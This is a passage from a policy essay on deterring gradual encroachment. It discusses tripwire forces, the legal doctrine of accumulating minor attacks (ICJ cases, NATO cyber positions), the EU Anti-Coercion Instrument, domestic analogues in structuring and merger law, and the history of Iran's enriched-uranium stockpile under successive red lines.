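Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small forces deter attacks. The deaths of those troops may not put enough pressure on the defender to act, and an attacker who expects a response may still hope to win before help arrives. In a 2016 war game by the research organisation RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. NATO would then have had to decide whether to start a much larger war to recover the lost ground.

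They also question the Berlin precedent. Archives that opened after Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor his successor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin. East German and Soviet officials discussed migration, diplomatic recognition and closing access to the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. The garrison may therefore have had no attack to deter. Or it may have made an attack look so hopeless that nobody planned one, and officials leave few records of options they never considered. The garrison did not prevent the blockade or the Berlin Wall, neither of which required killing Western soldiers.

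Korea provides better evidence, because Stalin discussed American troops when he decided whether to support an invasion. In March 1949, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to help him conquer the South. Stalin first asked how many American soldiers were stationed there. Kim said up to 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused to help, partly because he expected the Americans to interfere.

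By September 1949, North Korean officials estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops remained in South Korea. American leaders privately recognised that this small force was now a tripwire. Kim promised victory within days, and Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, telling him that "the war should be quick and speedy."

Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists had won the Chinese civil war that autumn, so Stalin had other reasons to change his mind. Some historians instead blame a January 1950 speech by Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, which seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and Stalin still worried about American intervention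 afterward.

In their third case, Reiter and Poast argue that a sizeable British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany. The German plan required a rapid march through Belgium to defeat France before Russia could mobilise. The Belgian chief of staff estimated that holding the fortress city of Liège would take 60,000 troops, but only 25,000 were there when Germany attacked. Germany took the city two days later than it had planned. German generals already assumed that Britain would enter the war, so a small tripwire force would have done little to change their expectations, but a larger force could have disrupted their timetable.

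The Belgian case is the weakest of the three because the British force never existed. Belgium was neutral, and Germany might have responded to a British army there with a new plan or an earlier war. The generals' papers are still useful evidence that an attacker can expect intervention and attack anyway.

Reiter and Poast advise governments to deploy enough troops to change the local balance of power, or else consider reducing their commitments. This is in effect an argument for denial, and it shares its drawback, since few states will station that many troops everywhere a rival might encroach. They also warn that a better-protected ally may take more risks. That matters in the China Seas, where Green and colleagues found that China often acted after an American ally had appeared to overreach.

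### Being bound and being believed

Whether a commitment forces the defender to act is a separate question from whether the challenger believes the defender will act. In the running example from Maass's model, with a punishment of 7, the challenger attacks unless it thinks the chance of a response is above one half. Suppose a tripwire raises the real chance from 40 to 90 per cent, but the challenger's estimate rises only to 45 per cent. The challenger attacks and probably starts a fight that neither side wanted. If the real chance is 20 per cent but the challenger believes it is 60 per cent, the commitment deters the attack even though the defender would probably have backed down.

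Britain's war for the Falklands fits the first pattern. Argentina's government wrongly hoped that a quick seizure would discourage a broader response. The United States similarly sent troops to defend South Korea in 1950, after the small force already there had failed to deter the invasion. A defender's record of fighting when challenged is therefore weak evidence of whether its commitments prevent challenges.

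A challenger who firmly believes the defender will respond may still attack, as the German generals did in 1914. A tripwire adds little to the defender's military strength, so it is least likely to deter a challenger who expects to win quickly or will accept a long fight.

### Leaders who keep their options open

Reiter's book *Untied Hands* (2025) goes further, arguing that leaders avoid commitments that would remove their choice. In his account, Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe for the purpose of drawing the United States into a war if those soldiers were killed. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials recognised that soldiers' deaths might have this effect, and they took steps to make both deaths and escalation less likely.

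This is good evidence that the officials wanted flexibility, but it also suggests they took the tripwire effect seriously. If they had expected to still be free to choose after American soldiers died, they would have had less reason to take precautions. The Soviets could not be sure the precautions would work either.

Some governments give up their freedom to reconsider, as Norway did with its mobilisation directive of 1949, but Norway was preparing for an invasion that could have ended its independence. A government has much less reason to bind itself over a reef or a fishing ground, so this kind of commitment is hardest to obtain against salami tactics.

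The deaths of soldiers abroad have not consistently led to escalation. The United States abruptly withdrew its troops from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of them in 1983, according to the Cato Institute. Reiter and Poast note that it also withdrew from Somalia after the deaths in Mogadishu in 1993, and that President Roosevelt did not retaliate when German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in 1941. By contrast, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor in December 2019, the Trump administration launched airstrikes on the militia it blamed, according to the International Crisis Group (2023).

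The number of deaths clearly did not determine these responses. The troops in Beirut and Mogadishu were also on peacekeeping missions, so the United States could leave without handing an ally's territory to an invader. The two withdrawals are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after an attack on American troops in South Korea. Leaders can also reduce the pressure they face by being vague about who was responsible for an attack. International Crisis Group notes that American officials have described the groups that attacked their forces only vaguely.

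### Experiments on tripwires

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested whether the presence of American troops in a country makes the public more willing to defend it. They described their first results in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They showed 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied fifteen details, including the number of American troops in the victim's country. The table gives the approximate effect of several of these details on support for American intervention.

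| Detail in the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| A few thousand US troops present | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
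| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The participants cared much more about the likely result and the expected losses than about the troops already there. A force of tens of thousands had no more effect than one of a few thousand. But nobody had attacked the troops in these scenarios, so the experiment tested only the effect of their presence, not of their deaths.

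Musgrave and Ward then ran two experiments that included attacks on American troops. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) found that such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the increase reflected a wish for revenge more than concern about the country's reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023), which used paired scenarios and short fictional reports, concluded that the effect is at best "far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

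The difference between revenge and reputation matters to an ally. A public that wants revenge might be satisfied by an airstrike on the attacker, which would do little for an ally that needs an army to recover its land.

Earlier experiments suggest that deaths can still make it harder for a leader to back down. Reiter and Poast describe a study by Michael Tomz in which a president threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. Americans disapproved more if they had read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain, using a hostage crisis in which four British pilots had died. In both studies, the leader had also failed to carry out an explicit threat, so the results don't show whether deaths have this effect without one.

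Reputation plays a larger role in a survey reported by Vandenbroeck. Asked about a crisis with China, 63 per cent of Republicans said the United States needed to respond with force to maintain its reputation. This shows that many voters accept Schelling's argument, but it doesn't measure how much the deaths of American troops would change their minds, which is what a tripwire depends on.

### When the attacker denies it

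A challenger can also weaken the demand for a response by denying what it did. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) tested this in three experiments with representative samples of Americans. Participants read a fictional report that foreign ships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two. Everyone saw evidence of who was responsible. Half then read that the accused government claimed responsibility, and half that it denied involvement. Participants rated their support for condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and war. Bloch and McManus combined these ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

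In the first experiment, with 954 participants, independent observers said the ships looked Iranian, and a denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points. In the second, with 477 participants, the accused country was Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States, and the drop was about 20 points. Uncertainty about who was responsible explained more of the drop than reduced concern about reputation or a weaker sense of insult, so many participants apparently gave the denial some weight.

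In the third experiment, with 492 participants, Iran was again the accused country, but the evidence was much stronger and included eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and investigative reporting. The drop was less than a quarter as large as in the first experiment and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In another experiment, Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon used a scenario of an explosion at a NATO base and found that support for an airstrike or war did not differ significantly depending on whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility.

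These results suggest that a denial works best when the evidence leaves room for doubt. That gives defenders a reason to publish detailed proof, as the Philippine coast guard has tried to do. But Bloch and McManus ran their third experiment ten months after the first, so events in between may explain part of the difference. They also compared a denial only with an open claim of responsibility, which may have made people angrier than silence would have, so their results do not show how much a denial would help a challenger who could have stayed silent instead.

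Advance commitments are less likely to hold when the attacker denies the act, as when soldiers attack without insignia, because the defender's government can treat doubt about who was responsible as a reason to wait. China's coast guard operates openly, so denial is of little use to it.

### From survey answers to a crisis

A small change in public opinion can matter if opinion is closely divided. A rise from 48 to 51 per cent gives a leader a majority for intervention, while a rise from 30 to 33 probably changes little. We cannot tell from an average effect of three points which situation a president will face.

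Leaders also influence public opinion. Reiter and Poast cite research in which presidential rhetoric greatly reduced the disapproval that follows a broken threat. They also quote the political scientist Rachel Stein, who finds that a vengeful public does not usually force a reluctant leader into war. Its anger gives leaders support that they can choose whether to use. After a real attack, the president's speeches, the opposition's response and days of news coverage would all affect opinion, but someone reading a short report labelled as fiction encounters none of these.

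Most of these experiments surveyed Americans, whose country is militarily stronger than most possible attackers. Bloch and McManus expect denials to make less difference in weaker countries, where many people would oppose escalation with or without a denial. A Philippine or Estonian government might also ignore public anger because it could not win a larger fight, or respond without public support because it feared losing the country.

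Surveys of the defender's public don't measure what the challenger believes. Soviet records are better evidence of that, and those on Korea show that Stalin asked how many American soldiers there were and how quickly North Korea could win. But this was a single decision by a dictator, and other leaders may pay more attention to foreign opinion. Historians don't have comparable records of how the Russian and Chinese governments judged American commitments before Russia seized Crimea and China built on the Spratly reefs.

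## Laws that judge a series of acts as a whole

Governments are reluctant to commit to fighting over something small, and international law also restrains them. A state generally may not use force unless it has suffered an armed attack, and small encroachments are rarely serious enough to count as one. The accumulation-of-events doctrine is the legal argument that several minor attacks can together amount to an armed attack that permits self-defence. Lawyers also call it the pinprick theory, or *Nadelstichtaktik*.

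### The armed-attack threshold

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not define an armed attack, but the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" qualify. Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its waters and supporting the contra rebels. The Court judged gravity by an operation's "scale and effects", and gave a "mere frontier incident" as an example of something that falls short.

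A state that suffers lesser force can still protest, cut off trade or take countermeasures, which means suspending obligations it owes to the offender. But the Court ruled that lesser force did not entitle an ally to respond with force on the victim's behalf. This helps a challenger that uses salami tactics, because it can use a little force at a time without giving its victim's allies a legal right to use force against it.

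The United States does not accept this threshold. It has consistently argued that a state may use force in self-defence against any illegal use of force. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes this as an outlier view. A government that takes the American view has less need to add attacks together. But that view does not cover slices that involve no force, such as coast guard patrols that occupy a lagoon without firing a shot.

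Supporters of accumulation add up incidents only if they are related. A legal handbook by Terry Gill and Dieter Fleck describes "a series of smaller related armed incidents" that share the purpose of destabilising the victim or extracting political concessions. The attacks must therefore have a common aim and come from the same attacker, or from attackers working together. They must also be close enough in time to form one campaign, though no treaty or court has fixed the interval. If two countries' border guards exchange fire every few years, each time over a different quarrel, the clashes probably do not form a continuing armed attack.

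### Three judgments

In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court found that Nicaragua was responsible for some incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. It had little information about their circumstances and motives, which made it difficult to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. It rejected the American claim for other reasons, including that neither Honduras nor Costa Rica had asked the United States for help in self-defence. The word "collectively" has encouraged supporters of the doctrine, since the Court had no reason to use it if only single acts could count.

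The United States began its measures months after the Salvadoran government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, so the Court did not accept that the measures were necessary.

The *Oil Platforms* case tested the doctrine more directly. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. The United States told the Security Council that the missile was the latest in a series of Iranian attacks. Iran sued, and the International Court of Justice (2003) examined the incidents one at a time.

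| Incident in 1987 | Why the Court discounted it |
|---|---|
| A mine damaged the American-flagged Bridgeton | No proof that anyone laid the mine to harm American ships |
| A mine damaged the American-owned Texaco Caribbean | The ship did not fly the American flag |
| American forces boarded an Iranian vessel carrying mines | No evidence that any minelaying was aimed at the United States |
| Iranian forces allegedly fired on American helicopters | No persuasive evidence |
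| A missile hit the Sea Isle City | Not aimed at that particular ship, and no proof that Iran fired it |

The Court first discounted nearly all the incidents that the United States wanted it to consider together. It then concluded that "even taken cumulatively", and even if Iran was responsible for all of them, the incidents did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States.

The pattern did not prove who was responsible for a particular attack either. In April 1988, a mine damaged the American warship Samuel B. Roberts and injured ten sailors. Searchers found mines nearby with serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because both Iran and Iraq were then laying mines. A statistical alarm might have shown that attacks on shipping were increasing, but not who laid that mine.

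This standard is hard to meet against salami tactics because the early slices may not have been thoroughly investigated. The United States could not produce fragments of the missile that hit the Sea Isle City, and a Kuwaiti officer gave his statement about the missile's flight ten years after the attack. A government that might someday rely on a series of attacks has to collect evidence about each one soon after it happens, including those it has decided to ignore.

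In the *Armed Activities* case, Uganda argued that it was defending itself against rebels based in the Democratic Republic of the Congo when its troops pushed deep into that country from August 1998. The majority rejected this claim in 2005, holding that even if the attacks on Uganda could be regarded as cumulative, the Congolese government was not responsible for them. *Declaration by Judge Koroma* (2005) describes this as consistent with the Court's earlier decisions. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* says the Court treated the two countries unevenly, but notes its finding that a series of attacks on Uganda had taken place.

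The Court has never upheld a claim of self-defence that depended on accumulation, but it has not rejected the doctrine. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, finds that scholars generally support the doctrine and that there is "potential" support from judges, but says it is not clearly established law.

### Reactions in the Security Council

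States have also made the argument in the UN Security Council, usually after using force. In March 1964, British aircraft attacked a fort at Harib in Yemen. Britain said it was defending the Federation of South Arabia, which was under its protection, against a series of Yemeni raids. The Council deplored the attack and condemned reprisals as incompatible with the purposes of the United Nations. In 1966, it censured Israel for a raid on the village of Samu, then under Jordanian control. In 1985, Israel bombed the PLO's headquarters in Tunisia, citing a series of terrorist attacks. The Council condemned the bombing by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

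These resolutions are weak evidence against the doctrine itself. A government could accept that small attacks add up and still think a particular response was too late, too destructive or aimed at the wrong country. Council members also vote according to their alliances. But a state that relies on the doctrine has good reason to expect condemnation, which raises the burden of retaliating (r in Maass's model).

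### NATO and cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have revived interest in the doctrine because few of them are serious enough on their own to count as armed attacks. At their Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO's leaders agreed that the impact of significant malicious cumulative cyber activities "might, in certain circumstances, be considered as amounting to an armed attack". Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. But the leaders set no threshold for the number of attacks or the amount of damage, and left each decision to the North Atlantic Council, where every member has to agree.

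France had taken a similar position two years earlier. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* reproduces the defence ministry's view that cyberattacks too minor to count separately could together amount to an armed attack if their accumulated effects were grave enough. France would also count minor cyberattacks that accompany a physical armed attack, provided the attackers are coordinated. France requires a state to be behind the attacks, directly or indirectly. Singapore also accepts that a series of cyberattacks can qualify if they come from one actor or from several "acting in concert".

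Brazil and the Netherlands are more cautious. In the CCDCOE collection, Brazil argues that states should interpret self-defence restrictively, because the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks could make abuses impossible to verify. The Netherlands emphasises the heavy burden of proof on a state that claims self-defence.

In the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), the EU's governments agreed that several cyber operations could together be comparable to a physical use of force. O'Meara cites this as apparent support for accumulation, but the passage concerns whether an operation is a use of force, and the governments added that not every use of force is an armed attack. Their discussion of self-defence does not mention combined effects.

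No alliance has yet taken collective military action because of a rule of this kind. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The EU's similar clause, Article 42(7), has also been invoked only once, by France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. In both cases, a single day's attacks were grave enough to invoke the clause without counting earlier ones. Albania, a NATO member, came closer to testing the 2021 statement. It blamed Iran for a cyberattack that shut down government services in July 2022, then for another on its border systems that September. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

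These positions permit a response without requiring one. They may make retaliation easier to defend diplomatically, but a government that thinks retaliation would do it too much harm can still do nothing. They also give a challenger no definite limit, because nobody has said how much a series of acts must add up to before it justifies a response.

### Adding up victims and attackers

Paul Ducheine, a Dutch brigadier general at NATO's Defence College, wants to extend the doctrine further. In the Lieber Institute's *The "Aggregated" Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), he proposes that NATO could judge attacks together even if they are of different kinds, on different members and by different attackers. He illustrates this with an imaginary day, 7 December 2031.

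On that day, a corrupted software update disables payments on Apple devices across Europe, and online agitators turn the public's anger into riots. Ransomware halts a European rail network, but one train keeps running and collides with another, killing several people. In Sweden, someone sabotages a substation, which cuts power and heating in Stockholm and electricity in part of Denmark. Ducheine thinks each of these events, on its own, would probably not count as an armed attack.

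The next day, investigators trace the software update to Belarusian internet addresses, intelligence officials attribute the ransomware to a Chechen hacking group with strong ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Swedish police arrest three people with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic credentials over the sabotage. NATO's council meets on 9 December and decides that the three events together are an armed attack. Three days later, it declares that members may use force in self-defence.

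To reach that result, the council has to combine things in three ways. It has to count the deaths, riots and blackouts together. It has to treat harm to Sweden, Denmark and the other countries as harm to the alliance, which is the easiest step because Article 5 already provides for it. It also has to treat a hacking group, some saboteurs and whoever altered the update as a single attacker.

That last addition is the most doubtful. Ducheine compares it to an invasion of West Germany by two members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, for which NATO would probably have held every member of the pact responsible. But the Warsaw Pact was a declared alliance with a joint command, while NATO would have to prove that the hackers and saboteurs shared a command. If investigators are 80 per cent sure that Russia directed each of the three attacks, and the evidence for each is independent, the chance that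 Russia directed all three is only 51 per cent. The attacks fell on the same day, which makes a common plan more likely, but the International Court of Justice did not accept matching serial numbers as conclusive.

Ducheine agrees that the council would need reliable evidence and that gathering it often takes significant time. He says such a decision would be the first of its kind, and he expects it to strengthen deterrence. No cases yet exist to test that expectation.

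### Whether aggregation permits too much force

Critics worry that a defender could save up years of minor grievances and use them to justify a war. A defender could also count some grievances twice. Suppose a country suffers twenty raids, each doing one unit of harm, and immediately retaliates in kind against ten of them. If it later responds to the whole series with an operation doing twenty units of harm, it has answered those ten raids twice. Brazil warns that loose rules on self-defence in cyberspace could lead to persistent military action by individual states, outside the control of the Security Council.

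Supporters can reply that the total determines only whether a state may use force, not how much. Under the ordinary rules, force must be necessary to stop an attack and proportionate to that purpose. If destroying one launch site would end the raids, the defender may destroy only that site, however many raids came before. O'Meara adds that the whole response must not do excessive harm to civilians or other states. He acknowledges that a long cyber campaign makes the right amount of force harder to judge, and advises defenders to limit their first responses until they understand the full threat.

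How well this reply works depends on what the defender is allowed to aim for. A legal submission in JUSTICE, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, argues that a state may take all measures required to end an attack and avoid any future attack from the same source. If an armed group will keep attacking for as long as it exists, that aim could justify trying to destroy it. Aiming only to stop the present series of raids would justify much less.

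Judges can also consider a defender's acts together. After the mine damaged the Samuel B. Roberts, the United States attacked more Iranian platforms as part of a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The International Court of Justice refused to judge the platform attacks separately. It found that neither those attacks nor the whole operation was a proportionate response to a mine that had killed nobody. In Uganda's case, the Court observed that seizing towns and airports hundreds of kilometres inside the Congo did not seem proportionate to cross-border raids.

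But the Court did not rule until fifteen years after the last American attack. Iran received no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not violated the trade treaty under which Iran had sued. The reply to the critics is therefore stronger in law than in practice, since a court is unlikely to stop a government that overreacts.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument covers economic pressure without raising the question of armed force. In 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, and Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs. The European Commission proposed the instrument that December, and it took effect in December 2023.

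The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. To decide whether this has happened, officials consider how severe, frequent and long-lasting the measures are, and whether the government is engaged in "a pattern of interference", which can include pressure on countries outside the EU. One sufficiently serious measure can qualify without a pattern, but officials can also take earlier incidents into account without showing that each was serious.

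The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council of member governments to confirm the finding within eight weeks, or normally ten if delayed. The Council decides by qualified majority so, unlike in NATO, a single government cannot block the decision. The EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict investment or exclude foreign companies from public contracts, unless enough member states object. The Commission normally has up to six months to decide whether to take such measures.

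The whole process could therefore take about a year. The Philippines lost Scarborough Shoal in a little over two months, less time than the Commission has for its first step. The delay matters less for trade than for territory, because governments can lift a customs ban more easily than they can remove a military base.

By early 2026, the EU had not used the instrument. That January, President Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to use it. Trump withdrew the threat within days. The instrument may have contributed to his decision, but his threat had also unsettled financial markets, and the EU had prepared ordinary retaliatory tariffs.

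### Split deposits and serial acquisitions

Inside a country, an authority can demand records and punish people who break the rules. American law on cash deposits shows how much this helps. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several deposits were made by or for the same person on one business day, it must add them together. Three such deposits of $4,000 at different branches make $12,000, so the bank must file a report.

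A customer could avoid the daily total by depositing $4,000 on each of three days. Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, whatever the interval between them. A bank's computers can easily apply the daily total. The law against splitting covers people who adapt to the daily total, but prosecutors have to prove what the customer intended. International lawyers also have to prove intent, but they cannot search the attacker's files or question its employees under oath.

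These powers let the government enforce the rule routinely, though routine enforcement does not show how much crime the rule prevents. They also make mistakes more damaging. The Internal Revenue Service used the law to seize money from small businesses that had made frequent deposits of just under $10,000. In 2017, a Treasury inspector general found that most of the owners in the cases he sampled had earned the money legally. The agency had already changed its policy, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money that people were trying to hide in connection with another crime. The objection about disproportionate force also applies to these domestic laws, but here the legislature could correct the problem.

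Merger law has been less successful against gradual gains. American companies must notify the government before acquisitions above a threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. A buyer who acquires shares in one company a few at a time must count the shares it already holds toward that threshold, but one who buys fifteen separate companies for $50 million each could spend $750 million without having to notify the government.

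In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued guidelines under which they may examine a whole series of acquisitions instead of only the latest. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the FTC's chairman kept them in force in February 2025, after the change of administration. The FTC had used this reasoning in September 2023, when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners for buying more than a dozen medical practices in Texas over about a decade.

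A delay like this can make a remedy hard to obtain, even for an agency with strong legal powers. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020 to undo both purchases, arguing that they were part of a strategy of buying up rivals. The FTC had access to Facebook's internal emails and could ask a judge to break the company up. But it had to show that Facebook, now called Meta, still held a monopoly. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FTC had not shown this, because Meta by then faced competition from TikTok and YouTube.

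## Iran's uranium as a test of limits on a total

Uranium is easier to add up than cyberattacks or company purchases, because inspectors can weigh it. Since 2012, other governments have tried several times to limit how much enriched uranium Iran holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran's stock every few months until June 2025, so we can see how it changed as the limits, rewards and threats changed. Iran says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's news report *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

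### Weight and purity

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. To enrich uranium, a country turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges to remove the other atoms. If no uranium-235 were lost, those 7 atoms would be among about 190 atoms in total at 3.67 per cent enrichment, a level suitable for power stations. They would be among 35 at 20 per cent, 12 at 60 per cent, and 8 at 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons. Most of the work therefore comes early, and going from 60 to 90 per cent takes little more work.

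The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Ignoring losses, that takes about 680 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, 125 kg at 20 per cent or 42 kg at 60 per cent. Breakout time, the time needed to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, depends on how much uranium a country has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges can enrich it further.

A country with enough material still has to build the weapon. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, thought Iran would probably need another year or two to make one that a missile could carry.

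### Netanyahu's line

In September 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not finish the medium stage of enrichment, meaning 20 per cent. He did not specify a weight, but analysts took him to mean about 240 kg of gas at that level. In *Defining Our Red Lines*, Singh (2012) cited an estimate that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. He argued that defining red lines would help diplomacy and prevent a war.

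Iran continued to enrich uranium but turned much of the enriched gas into oxide powder to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA reported that by November 2013 Iran had produced 410 kg of gas enriched to 20 per cent but held only 196 kg. Iran could turn the powder back into gas, but this would take time and inspectors might notice.

The threat may have encouraged Iran to stay below the line, but Iran had already used about 71 kg of the gas for conversion by August 2012, before Netanyahu's speech. It also needed reactor fuel, and in 2013 it was talking secretly with the United States and elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a deal. While it stayed below the limit on one kind of uranium, Iran increased its installed centrifuges from more than 11,000 to about 19,000, which would let it make weapons-grade material faster.

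### Weak points in nuclear red lines

In 2017, Dan Altman and the political scientist Nicholas Miller identified four weaknesses in such lines that a state can exploit, including the imprecision and incompleteness that also weaken territorial red lines. The table gives an example of each.

| Weakness | What a state can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: little changes at the line | Go slightly over it | In 2016, Iran twice exceeded a limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, used in some reactors, by less than a tonne |
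| Imprecise: the words have more than one meaning | Dispute what counts | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons, and in 1968 its ambassador suggested that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count |
| Incomplete: the line leaves another route open | Take that route | Iran added centrifuges while limiting its stock of 20 per cent gas |
| Unverifiable: others cannot see a breach | Hide it | Iran built an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, which became public in 2009 |

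A cap also has to be low enough that a holding just under it is tolerable, because a challenger can take everything up to the limit.

Hymans and Gratias compared President Obama's red line, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's broader demand that Iran have no nuclear weapons capability. Obama's line left Iran free to accumulate uranium, and inspectors did not track the later work of building a weapon. Netanyahu's line covered more, but there was no obvious point at which "capability" began. In Hymans and Gratias's view, he implicitly treated one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as nearly equivalent to a bomb. His line on uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent gave inspectors something they could measure, but it did not cover the centrifuges.

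A determined government may cross even a clear line, so a weak line does not explain every breach. Lebovic (2016) thinks in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw the line. He warns that a preference for tangible indicators can distract governments from what the other side wants.

### The 300 kg cap

Under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and diluted or converted its gas enriched to 20 per cent. In July 2015, it reached a fuller agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For fifteen years, Iran could hold at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia to get below the cap. In return, it received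 relief from sanctions.

The cap left a margin, because the gas contained about 203 kg of uranium and only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's amount for one bomb. The agreement also closed the gaps in Netanyahu's line. It counted oxide, limited the level of enrichment, and for ten years allowed Iran to enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges. Inspectors monitored the production of centrifuge parts, which made it harder to equip a secret plant. The American government estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year.

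The agreement also included an unusual advance commitment, which diplomats called "snapback". If a participant complained of a serious breach and the dispute went unresolved, the UN Security Council would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. A single veto would bring the sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

Small breaches did not lead to such a severe response. When Iran slightly exceeded the heavy-water limit, the other governments did not restore sanctions, and Iran sent the excess abroad. Heavy water can help a country produce plutonium, but the extra tonne was not important enough to end the agreement over.

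The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency verified Iran's implementation of its commitments from January 2016 to May 2019. At the agency's last quarterly count in that period, Iran held about 174 kg of uranium, below the 203 kg allowed.

### Growth after the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed below the cap for another year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. It then dropped its commitments in steps, exceeding the cap in July 2019, starting enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reaching 60 per cent that April. The table uses the IAEA's measurements and estimates of contained uranium.

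| Date | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Part enriched up to 60 per cent (kg) |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2019 | 174 | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 0 |
| May 2021 | 3,241 | 2.4 |
| August 2021 | 2,441 | 10.0 |
| February 2025 | 8,294 | 274.8 |
| May 2025 | 9,248 | 408.6 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 440.9 |

Between May and August 2021, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium fell by a quarter, while the amount enriched to 60 per cent quadrupled. Iran was using its lower-enriched uranium to make the more highly enriched kind. Anyone who watched only the total would have thought the danger was decreasing.

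The largest increase came shortly before the war. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), Iran added 133.8 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in about three months, enough for roughly three bombs if enriched further. By June, its total stockpile of enriched uranium was nearly 49 times the 2015 cap.

By February 2022, Iran had also crossed Netanyahu's old line. The 240 kg of gas that analysts inferred from his speech contains about 162 kg of uranium, and the IAEA estimated that Iran had 182 kg enriched to 20 per cent, in addition to its 60 per cent stock. Israel did not openly attack the enrichment plants until more than three years later. In August 2024, *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024) was still urging American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a red line. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly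 moving such lines damages the credibility of the governments that draw them.

### Why Iran stopped complying

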